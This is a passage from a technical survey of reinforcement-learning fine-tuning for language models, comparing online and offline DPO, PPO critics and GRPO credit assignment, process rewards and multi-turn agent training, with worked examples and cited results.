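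In their experiments, however, online training outperformed offline training by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points, whatever fraction of the human data they used. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original human comparisons picked the best and the worst. Online training also improved models that had already gone through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

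Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. More data alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped. A difference in regularisation can't be the whole reason either, since both versions used the same kind. They did find that separate reward models predicted held-out human choices better than implicit rewards did, even with the same starting network and data.

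They suggest that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. To judge a route through a maze, one need only check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the best direction at every square. Similarly, a reward model learns $r$, whereas DPO must learn something equivalent to the soft Q-function, which already contains the solution to the planning problem. Learning a simple reward first limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

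If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. With summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. When the reward was the word overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge can't compute without knowing that summary, online training brought no improvement.

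Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the related explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct response once in $10^{12}$ attempts, the trained model can rank responses perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one.

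They confirmed this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where checking a solution is believed to be much easier than finding one. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 per cent for the separate reward model, even though it couldn't generate any correct routes. This result also counts against Swamy and colleagues' account, under which the implicit model should be less accurate, but it comes from one artificial task.

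Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another wording of the same answer. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement to disagreement, using four phrasings of each. Both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Training had therefore reversed their ranking of nearly every paraphrased pair.

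In more realistic tests with six models, separate reward models were again more robust to paraphrases and translations. But DPO's implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

Swamy and colleagues' two special tasks don't distinguish between these explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and a reward for word overlap depends on wording by design, so relying on particular tokens would hurt an implicit reward less in both tasks.

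In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also finds that a separate preference model is a key reason repeated rounds of DPO outperform offline training. Zhang's method, DP3O, first trains such a model, then trains the policy offline on its estimated preference probabilities. If annotators would choose BB over AA five times out of six, a single human label records only one of those choices, whereas a good preference model reduces the noise by providing the probability, 0.83. DP3O avoids generating new responses during policy training, but it needs the separate model that DPO was designed to remove.

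## Does it help to assign credit to single tokens?

Online training has to turn the score of a whole response into a change in the probability of each token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a critic to estimate how much each token contributed to the score, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives every token in a response the same credit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO produced strong results in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Whether they lost anything depends on how noisy equal credit is and how well a critic can judge an unfinished response.

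### How PPO scores a token

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, and it learns to predict the final score from the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for the critic and its optimiser at 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, which doubles the memory needed for training.

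If the critic were exact, the advantage of a token would simply be the change in value that it causes. Since the critic makes mistakes, PPO has to decide how far to rely on its next prediction and how far to wait for the actual score. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two. It starts from the TD errors $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ and adds them up with shrinking weights:

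$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit depends only on the immediate change in the critic's prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, without a discount, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R(x,y) - V(s_t)$, the actual score minus the critic's prediction.

In the maths solution from earlier, a good choice of approach raises the chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent, a slip lowers it to 10 per cent, and the final answer is wrong.

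| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good approach | +0.3 | −0.025 | −0.4 |
| arithmetic slip | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the later slip gives the good approach a negative estimated advantage. This error averages out over many solutions. Seven in ten completions of the same approach succeed, so its estimated advantage averages $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times (-0.4) = 0.3$. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is right every time, but only because the critic in this example is exact. If the critic wrongly valued the text after the first step at 0.3, that step would get $-0.1$ in every sample, and averaging over more samples would not correct the error.

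With a fixed $\lambda$ below 1, the final score has little effect on the credit of early tokens in long responses. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 1,000 tokens, its weight in the first token's credit is less than $10^{-22}$, so that credit depends almost entirely on the critic. VAPO, a critic-based method from 2025, therefore sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha n)$ for a response of $n$ tokens. This keeps the final score's weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ however long the response is, which is 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

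PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good token from 0.5 to 0.6 counts in full, and raising it further gains nothing. For a bad token the gain stops at 0.4. GRPO uses the same clipped objective with a different estimate of the advantage.

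### Comparing responses to the same prompt

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and GRPO replace the critic with a comparison. Both sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets the advantage $\hat A_i$.

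Suppose the model writes four solutions to a maths problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each token of the correct solution gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each token of a wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Some code divides by $G - 1$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and $-0.5$ instead. Under RLOO the advantages are 1 and $-0.33$. In every version, the correct solution's advantage is three times the size of each wrong one's, and the four solutions' advantages sum to zero.

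The average reward that GRPO uses as a baseline includes the response's own reward, although a baseline isn't supposed to depend on the sampled action. This does little harm because, before the division by $\sigma_R$, the expected gradient is $(G-1)/G$ times the true one. With a group of four, it has the right direction and three quarters of the right length.

Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. In a large group, $\sigma_R$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt, so dividing by it multiplies the prompt's gradient by 2 when $p = 0.5$ and by about 10 when $p = 0.01$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO with large groups in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for each prompt instead of $p$. A network that could solve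 every problem would do so under either objective, but one with limited capacity would give up some success on problems of medium difficulty for success on very hard or very easy ones.

In small groups this extra weight often has no effect, because every advantage is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. Four responses are all wrong 96 per cent of the time at $p = 0.01$, and still 32 per cent of the time at $p = 0.25$.

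### What equal credit costs

Equal credit adds noise but gives the right gradient on average, even though some tokens matter far more than others. Crediting a token with $R(x,y) - V(x)$ instead of its own advantage adds $V(s_t) - V(x)$ to its average credit. That term is fixed before the model picks the token, so it cancels out of the average gradient, as any baseline does.

Giving every token the same advantage can make the gradient very noisy. For example, a response might consist of 1,000 independent fair coin tosses, each with its own adjustable logit, where only one toss decides whether the answer is right. Every toss gets the advantage of the whole response, which is $+0.5$ if the answer is right and $-0.5$ if it is wrong. The gradient for the decisive toss is always $+0.25$, while the gradient for each of the other 999 is $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ at random. The total variance of the gradient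 is therefore 999 times the squared length of its average.

Wei and colleagues call this ratio the noise scale, $\nu$. They approximate how well the gradient from a batch of $B$ responses points along the true one by

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient and the true gradient, so it measures bias. In the coin-toss example $c = 1$, and the expected cosine is about 0.10 with ten responses and 0.71 with 1,000. An exact critic with $\lambda = 0$ would give the correct gradient from a single response. With $\lambda = 1$, the same critic would remove only the noise from tosses after the decisive one, because it already predicts the result by then.

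Real language models share parameters among tokens, and many tokens are nearly certain, so the numbers will differ. But the formula still gives a testable prediction that critics should help most when each update uses few responses. This is because a critic reduces $\nu$ but its errors reduce $c$, and larger batches can make up for a high $\nu$ but not for a low $c$.

### Is GRPO only a bandit method?

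Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, think the whole description of fine-tuning as a Markov decision process (MDP) is misleading. It assumes, they say, that the state is only a list of past actions and that training splits the final reward evenly over the tokens. They argue that these assumptions reduce the MDP to a contextual bandit and GRPO to supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples.

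They start from the GRPO objective, drop the KL penalty and assume that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limits. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage and all wrong ones share one negative advantage. The objective then becomes a weighted sum that raises the log-probabilities of correct responses and lowers those of wrong ones. To test whether GRPO's weights matter, they replaced them with equal weights, still sampling from the current model and skipping groups in which all responses were right or all were wrong. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number using arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

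| Model and task | GRPO | PPO | Filtered, correct and wrong samples | Filtered, correct samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.8 | 91.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 81.9 | 83.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | – | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | – | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | – | 37.9 | 44.0 |

Samineni and colleagues call the performance comparable. This is true on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter model, where a difference of 0.6 points on about 1,000 test problems is well within sampling error. On Countdown, GRPO's lead of 5.5 points is more than 2.5 standard errors, though that doesn't account for differences between training runs. Filtered training had a large lead on MATH-500, where Llama-3.2-3B, after training on GSM8K, solved 49.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 34.0 per cent with GRPO.

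The bigger difficulty is that the experiments compare several policy gradient methods that weight samples differently, so it isn't surprising that the results are often close. Sampling from the current policy and weighting correct responses by $+1$ and wrong ones by $-1$ is REINFORCE with rewards of $+1$ and $-1$. Leaving aside any division by length, its average gradient for a prompt points in the direction of $\nabla p$, as GRPO's does. Training on correct samples alone is also REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, if the samples come from the current policy. "Supervised" usually implies a fixed set of target texts, but here the model writes the targets itself and they change with every update. In Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison, online training scored several percentage points higher than offline training.

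An MDP whose state records the whole history isn't degenerate, because the state satisfies the Markov property and each unfinished response still has a value. These values can still be useful for learning, even though a bandit that treats the whole response as one action has the same best policies. PPO estimates them and GRPO ignores them, although both train on the same process.

It is still true that GRPO assigns no credit within a response, and this seems to do little harm on tasks as easy as GSM8K. Samineni and colleagues also suggest that current methods may only refine abilities the pretrained model already has. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from the algebra, which would be the same even if training taught the model something new.

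### Why responses grow longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer responses as training went on. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO spreads credit, though many people took it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

The published GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so its effective score is $\hat A_i / |y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is its number of tokens. In the group of four, a wrong solution of 100 tokens scores $-0.58/100 = -0.0058$ and a wrong solution of 400 tokens scores $-0.0014$. A model that can't find the right answer can therefore reduce its penalty by writing more. Among correct solutions, shorter ones score higher.

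In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown runs, wrong answers became much longer late in training with GRPO and with filtered training that included wrong samples. When training used only correct samples, the length stayed about the same. This fits the explanation, but the problems a model still gets wrong late in training are also the harder ones, which may call for longer attempts anyway.

They blame the even spread of credit together with the scaling by length, but the scaling alone is enough to cause the problem. Without it, adding the same advantage over all tokens gives exactly the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, which contains no reward for length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore kept equal credit but removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for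 "GRPO done right". When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths, responses lengthened as the reward rose under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing even when the reward had nearly stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter without lowering accuracy. The growth was therefore partly an artefact, though some of it came with real improvement.

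Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length, so dividing by it scales every text's loss equally.

### How well critics judge unfinished responses

If equal credit is unbiased and a critic is not, a poor critic could easily be worse than none. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the accuracy of a PPO critic for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition maths. They compared its predictions with estimates of the true value of reasoning steps, which they made by having the model complete the solution from each step 256 times and averaging the results.

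The share of the critic's predictions that fell within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65 per cent over training. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more. Yet the critics explained between 70 and 90 per cent of the variance in returns, which is the standard measure of fit. A critic can reach such a figure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but to rank next steps it must detect the much smaller differences within one problem, which PPO uses when it bootstraps.

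VinePPO replaces the critic with samples. At each reasoning step it samples nine completions, uses their average score as the value, and gives every token in the step the resulting change in value as its advantage. By the same test, its values were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Most of the correct values must have been for easy cases, because an average of nine results of 0 or 1 is a multiple of 1/9 and can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Nine samples are plenty when success after a step is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success.

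Better value estimates led to faster learning. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates for DeepSeekMath 7B and nine times fewer for the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. Each update took up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one, so VinePPO reached that accuracy about 1.5 times faster for the larger model and 3 times faster for the smaller one. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than RLOO and GRPO on both models, with a wider margin on competition problems than on grade-school ones. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that assigning credit within a response can matter, though it comes from two models, both trained on maths.

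Wei and colleagues tested the prediction about batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems and Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by running terminal commands. For maths, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat it with batches of 1,024 or more. For the terminal tasks, which allow up to 65,536 tokens, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

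The computation required follows the same pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation. A critic thus helps get more out of scarce responses, but it loses its advantage once responses are plentiful and easy to generate.

Relying heavily on the critic worked worst in large batches, as the formula predicts. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the critic's predictions almost entirely replace the actual score for early tokens, and GRPO overtook this version of PPO in six of seven settings. In simulated control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of PPO with light bootstrapping, so the critic helped mainly by providing a baseline that changes during the episode. Wei and colleagues also measured the noise scale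 directly in these tasks. For the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, it rose from 144 in episodes of five steps to 4,032 in episodes of 200.

Wei and colleagues pretrained these critics and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the tests used for grading. Critics aren't usually trained this way, so an ordinary one might do less well. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

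Other work tries to improve the critic itself. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the noise in PPO's credit to the usual design, in which a network outputs a value directly, and proposes a generative critic instead. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) relies more heavily on the critic. Once a problem meets certain conditions, the model writes chunks of up to 10,000 tokens out of a budget of 50,000, and the critic's value at the end of each chunk replaces the final reward in the policy update. This avoids generating most of the tokens, but any systematic error in the critic directly biases the policy update.

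### Rewards for tokens and steps

Developers can also use the reward to assign credit to single tokens. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) first train a model with DPO, then give each token the reward $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and run PPO on these rewards. They report that their method, reinforced token optimisation, beat PPO by 7.5 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data, while PPO levelled off.

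If the DPO model were exactly optimal, these rewards would be a case of potential-based shaping and could speed up learning without changing its goal. A real DPO model is not optimal, and its rewards for a response can add up to a different total than the reward model's score. Part of the gain over PPO could therefore come from using a different reward rather than from giving it earlier. Testing the effect of timing alone would require a comparison run that gives the same total at the last token.

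Several groups have built process rewards, which score each step of a reasoning task, using only final results. They complete each partial solution many times and train a network on the success rates. Some use the success rate itself, a Q-value, as the reward for a step. Setlur and colleagues (2024) instead use the advantage, which is the change in the success rate. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that using any policy's advantages as rewards gives the same best policy as the original reward, while using Q-values may not.

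The help desk shows why. The lazy policy's Q-values are 4 for answering a vague request, 7 for asking about it, 9 for answering a clear request and 8 for asking about that. If these were the rewards, the best policy would keep asking about clear requests forever, collecting 8 each time. The advantages, in the same order, are 0, 3, 0 and $-1$. With these as rewards, the best policy asks until the request is clear and then answers, earning $1.25 \times 3 = 3.75$, which equals its improvement over the lazy policy's return of 4.

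A language model rewarded with its success rate at every step could do the same by adding harmless steps to a promising solution. The fault can also occur when episodes have a fixed length. Jia and colleagues construct a fixed-horizon process, with all returns between 0 and 1, in which using Q-values as rewards leads to a policy whose return is at least 1/3 below the best.

### Can final scores teach as much as step-by-step feedback?

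A final score seems to contain much less information than a score for every step. Jia and colleagues prove that, for learning from a fixed dataset, the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose the data consist of $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, collected by one policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, with only the total reward of each. The learner picks, from a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$ and totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned reward $\hat r$ misjudges the return $J(\pi)$ of every policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

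$$H^{3/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any action in any state at a given step more often than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does. Methods that learn from step rewards also need this kind of coverage. A learner can therefore fill in the missing step rewards and use any such method, with an increase in data that grows only polynomially with the number of steps. This increase can still be large, because the data needed to keep this bound fixed grow with $H^3$.

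Earlier analyses required coverage of whole episodes. In a ten-step process with one state per step and two actions, where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ chooses at random, a deterministic policy takes each of its actions twice as often as $\pi_{\text{off}}$, so $C = 2$, but it produces its one complete episode $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as often. The theorem replaces the 1,024 with 2. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same state, because errors in the step rewards that cancel in one combination of an episode's beginning and end will show up in another.

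Such combinations don't arise in text, because in the token-level view the last state and action identify the entire response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage then become essentially the same. If the reference model writes a particular 1,000-token solution with an average probability of 0.82 per token, a policy that always writes it has a coefficient of about $10^{86}$, which makes the bound useless. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty limits the best policy's coefficient to $e^{1/\beta}$, but this helps little when $\beta$ is tiny, as it is in some reasoning experiments.

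The theorem also concerns fixed datasets, and Jia and colleagues leave online learning to future work, so it can't settle whether PPO or GRPO is better. But if final scores contain enough information in principle, as the theorem suggests, then a gap between learning from outcomes and learning from steps should come from the algorithm. The experiments fit this view. VinePPO learned faster than PPO from the same final scores, without any human judgements of steps, and in Wei and colleagues' runs GRPO caught up once it had enough responses per update. For training on verifiable rewards, the practical choice is then between generating more responses and improving the value estimates.

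Human labels for single steps can change what the model is trained to do. An advantage computed from final scores rewards whatever raises the chance of a high score, including an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer, whereas a person checking that step would mark it as wrong. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people check each step of many maths solutions and used the labels to train a verifier, a model that judges solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over labels for final answers at about 8 per cent. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about models that write down their thoughts before predicting whether a solution is correct. Accurate predictions require those thoughts to contain information about the individual steps only if the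 outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right.

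## What changes when users and tools respond?

When a language model writes a single response, the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. Once a user replies or a program returns an output, the next state also contains text the model didn't choose. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) models a conversation as an MDP in which the state is the transcript up to the user's latest message and the action is the model's whole next message. The user's reply is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on everything said so far, and the finished conversation gets a single score. This is a general MDP with random transitions, like the original help desk, where a question cleared up a vague request with probability 0.8.

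Nobody can write down the probabilities of real users' replies, so developers now need model-free methods for their original purpose, handling unknown transitions. Policy gradients still work because their derivation does not use the transition probabilities. Training computes gradients for the tokens the model wrote and treats the replies as context.

Going back to an earlier state is harder with real users and tools. Developers can feed any transcript to the model again and have a simulated user continue it, but a real customer won't repeat the same conversation many times. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents (here, language models that act through tools) may send emails or delete files, which can't be undone. Outside a simulator, developers therefore often can't estimate a value by continuing from the same point many times.

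### Tokens, turns and whole tasks

Designers can treat each token or each turn as an action. If each token is an action, every transition is deterministic except the one after the token that ends a turn, which adds the user's or tool's reply. The earlier analysis of single responses still applies within a turn, so both choices lead to the same best policies unless discounting makes them differ.

Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, apply the discount only between turns, because a discount at every token would shrink the rewards for long messages, as it does for single responses. Their algorithm learns a soft Q-value for each token, and the reward is given at the last token of the turn. In their experiments, an action has up to 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016. This allows $32{,}016^{256}$ possible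 actions, but each update compares only the 32,016 options at one position. They report that their algorithm trained CodeLlama-7B to write better data-science code than a version of PPO did.

A whole task can't strictly be one action, because the model's later messages depend on the replies from users and tools. Developers treat it as one when they give every token in the transcript the same final score, as GRPO does within a single response. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all reinforcement learning methods for language models assign credit from complete returns. In a conversation, those returns also reflect chance variation in every reply.

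### Separating skill from luck

Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split a return into the part due to the agent's actions and the part due to chance. They imagine a second player, nature, who picks the next state after each action. Nature's advantage is

$$B^\pi(s,a,s') = V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

the value of the state that actually followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. With $A_t$ and $B_t$ for the agent's and nature's advantages at step $t$, the return of any episode is

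$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A_t + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1} B_t.$$

When transitions are deterministic, every $B$ is zero, so the advantages within a single response add up to its score minus the starting value.

The help-desk policy that asks until the request is clear and then answers has a value of 7.75 for a vague request and 9 for a clear one. A question clears up a vague request with probability 0.8, so the average value of the next state is $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 7.75 = 8.75$. Luck is therefore $9 - 8.75 = +0.25$ when the question clears up the request and $7.75 - 8.75 = -1.00$ when it fails. Weighted by probability, these average zero, since $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2 \times 1.00$.

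| Episode | Starting value | Advantages | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first question succeeds | 7.75 | 0 | +0.25 | 8 |
| the first fails, the second succeeds | 7.75 | 0 | −1.00 + 0.25 | 7 |

The same policy produced both episodes and made no mistakes in either. All the variation in its returns is luck.

The change in a critic's value from one turn to the next mixes the two parts. For a failed question, the TD error is $-1 + 7.75 - 7.75 = -1$, although asking was the best action and has an advantage of zero. This only adds noise to a policy gradient, because the luck averages out over many conversations. To remove the noise, a critic could value the transcript after the model's message but before the reply. Pan and Schölkopf instead learn $B$ from data. This requires estimating the transition probabilities, so they train a second network to do that, and their method is no longer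 purely model-free.

### Why the formulas for single responses fail

Under a KL penalty, the best distribution over single responses is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If this formula is applied to whole conversations with $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy already keeps asking questions until the request is clear, conversations that score 8 gain weight over those that score 7. The share of conversations in which the first question succeeds rises from 80 to 93 per cent. No policy can achieve this, because users decide how to reply. The matching formula for the soft value, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, gives 7.85, although no policy has an expected return above 7.75.

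DPO fails for a similar reason. For a single response, the sum of $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens is the reward minus the soft value of the prompt, which cancels when DPO compares two responses. Over a conversation the equation becomes

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R - V(x) - \sum_t B_t,$$

with the luck terms now computed from soft values. They don't cancel unless both conversations were equally lucky.

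If the reference policy is already optimal, the left-hand side is zero for both episodes in the table. But an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the episode that scored 8 to the one that scored 7 in 73 per cent of comparisons. When DPO trains on this pair, the shared first question cancels and the second question becomes less likely, even though asking again after a failed question is worth 7.75 and answering is worth only 4. Other pairs have the opposite effect, such as those where the assistant gave up after a failed question and scored 3. A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the loss still fits differences in skill to differences in return.

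### Scoring an agent's steps

One equation survives random transitions. In each state, the best policy still satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

because $Q$ already averages over everything that may happen next. Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage. It can't recover the reward without knowing the transitions, but it can score an agent's decisions. They take a released model as $\pi^*$ and its base version as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and combine the log-ratios of the tokens into a score for each step or each attempt. This needs no further training.

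In one test, a model attempted each task eight times, and the progress advantage was used to pick one attempt. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved this way with the percentage solved by greedy decoding, which makes a single attempt and always takes the most likely token.

| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B, greedy | Gemma4-4B, picked | Qwen3.5-9B, greedy | Qwen3.5-9B, picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
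| BFCLv4-MT (calling tools over several turns) | 19.0 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 32.0 | 45.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo (general tasks with tools) | 48.5 | 43.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 34.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| Average | 33.4 | 38.8 | 54.6 | 62.1 |

The best trained reward model in the comparison averaged 33.6 and 54.9 per cent. The gains come entirely from shopping and airline service, and on AgentDojo a single greedy attempt would have done better. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the results, though they report that a single fixed choice still beat the other methods.

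They also used the progress advantage to predict which attempts had succeeded. On the 50 airline tasks, it beat every trained reward model for all four agents tested. On 114 retail tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as a judge did better than the progress advantage for three of the four agents. For one of those three, Sonnet ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 90 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the progress advantage.

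The method has weaker theoretical support than its equation implies. Any language model is optimal for some reward, so the log-ratio measures progress on a task only if training optimised a reward related to that task. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check how close public models are to an optimum. For models trained without a KL penalty, they assume that clipping keeps the model near the reference, but clipping limits only the size of each update.

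A controlled experiment illustrates how luck limits the method. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, made 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, and again picked one attempt per puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work, choosing by score with the true reference model always found a successful attempt. With the base model as a stand-in, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move works with probability 0.8, choosing by score helped but was far from perfect, even with the true reference. An advantage leaves out luck by design, which is useful for judging decisions but makes it harder to tell which of several equally well-played attempts succeeded.

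### Learning from two continuations

One way to train turn by turn is to compare two messages written at the same point in a conversation. REFUEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, has the current policy talk to a simulated user. It then picks a random turn, has the policy write two messages there, and continues both conversations to the end. The difference between the final scores $R$ and $R'$ is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two messages' Q-values. The two conversations are identical before that turn, and the randomness after it averages out.

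REFUEL fits the policy to these differences by minimising

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the new policy may move from the old one. The squared loss matters because its minimum is at the average difference. Suppose one message always leads to a score of 6, and another leads to 7 four times in five and to 0 otherwise, which averages 5.6. A method that only records which conversation scored higher would favour the second message in 80 per cent of pairs. The average difference correctly favours the first.

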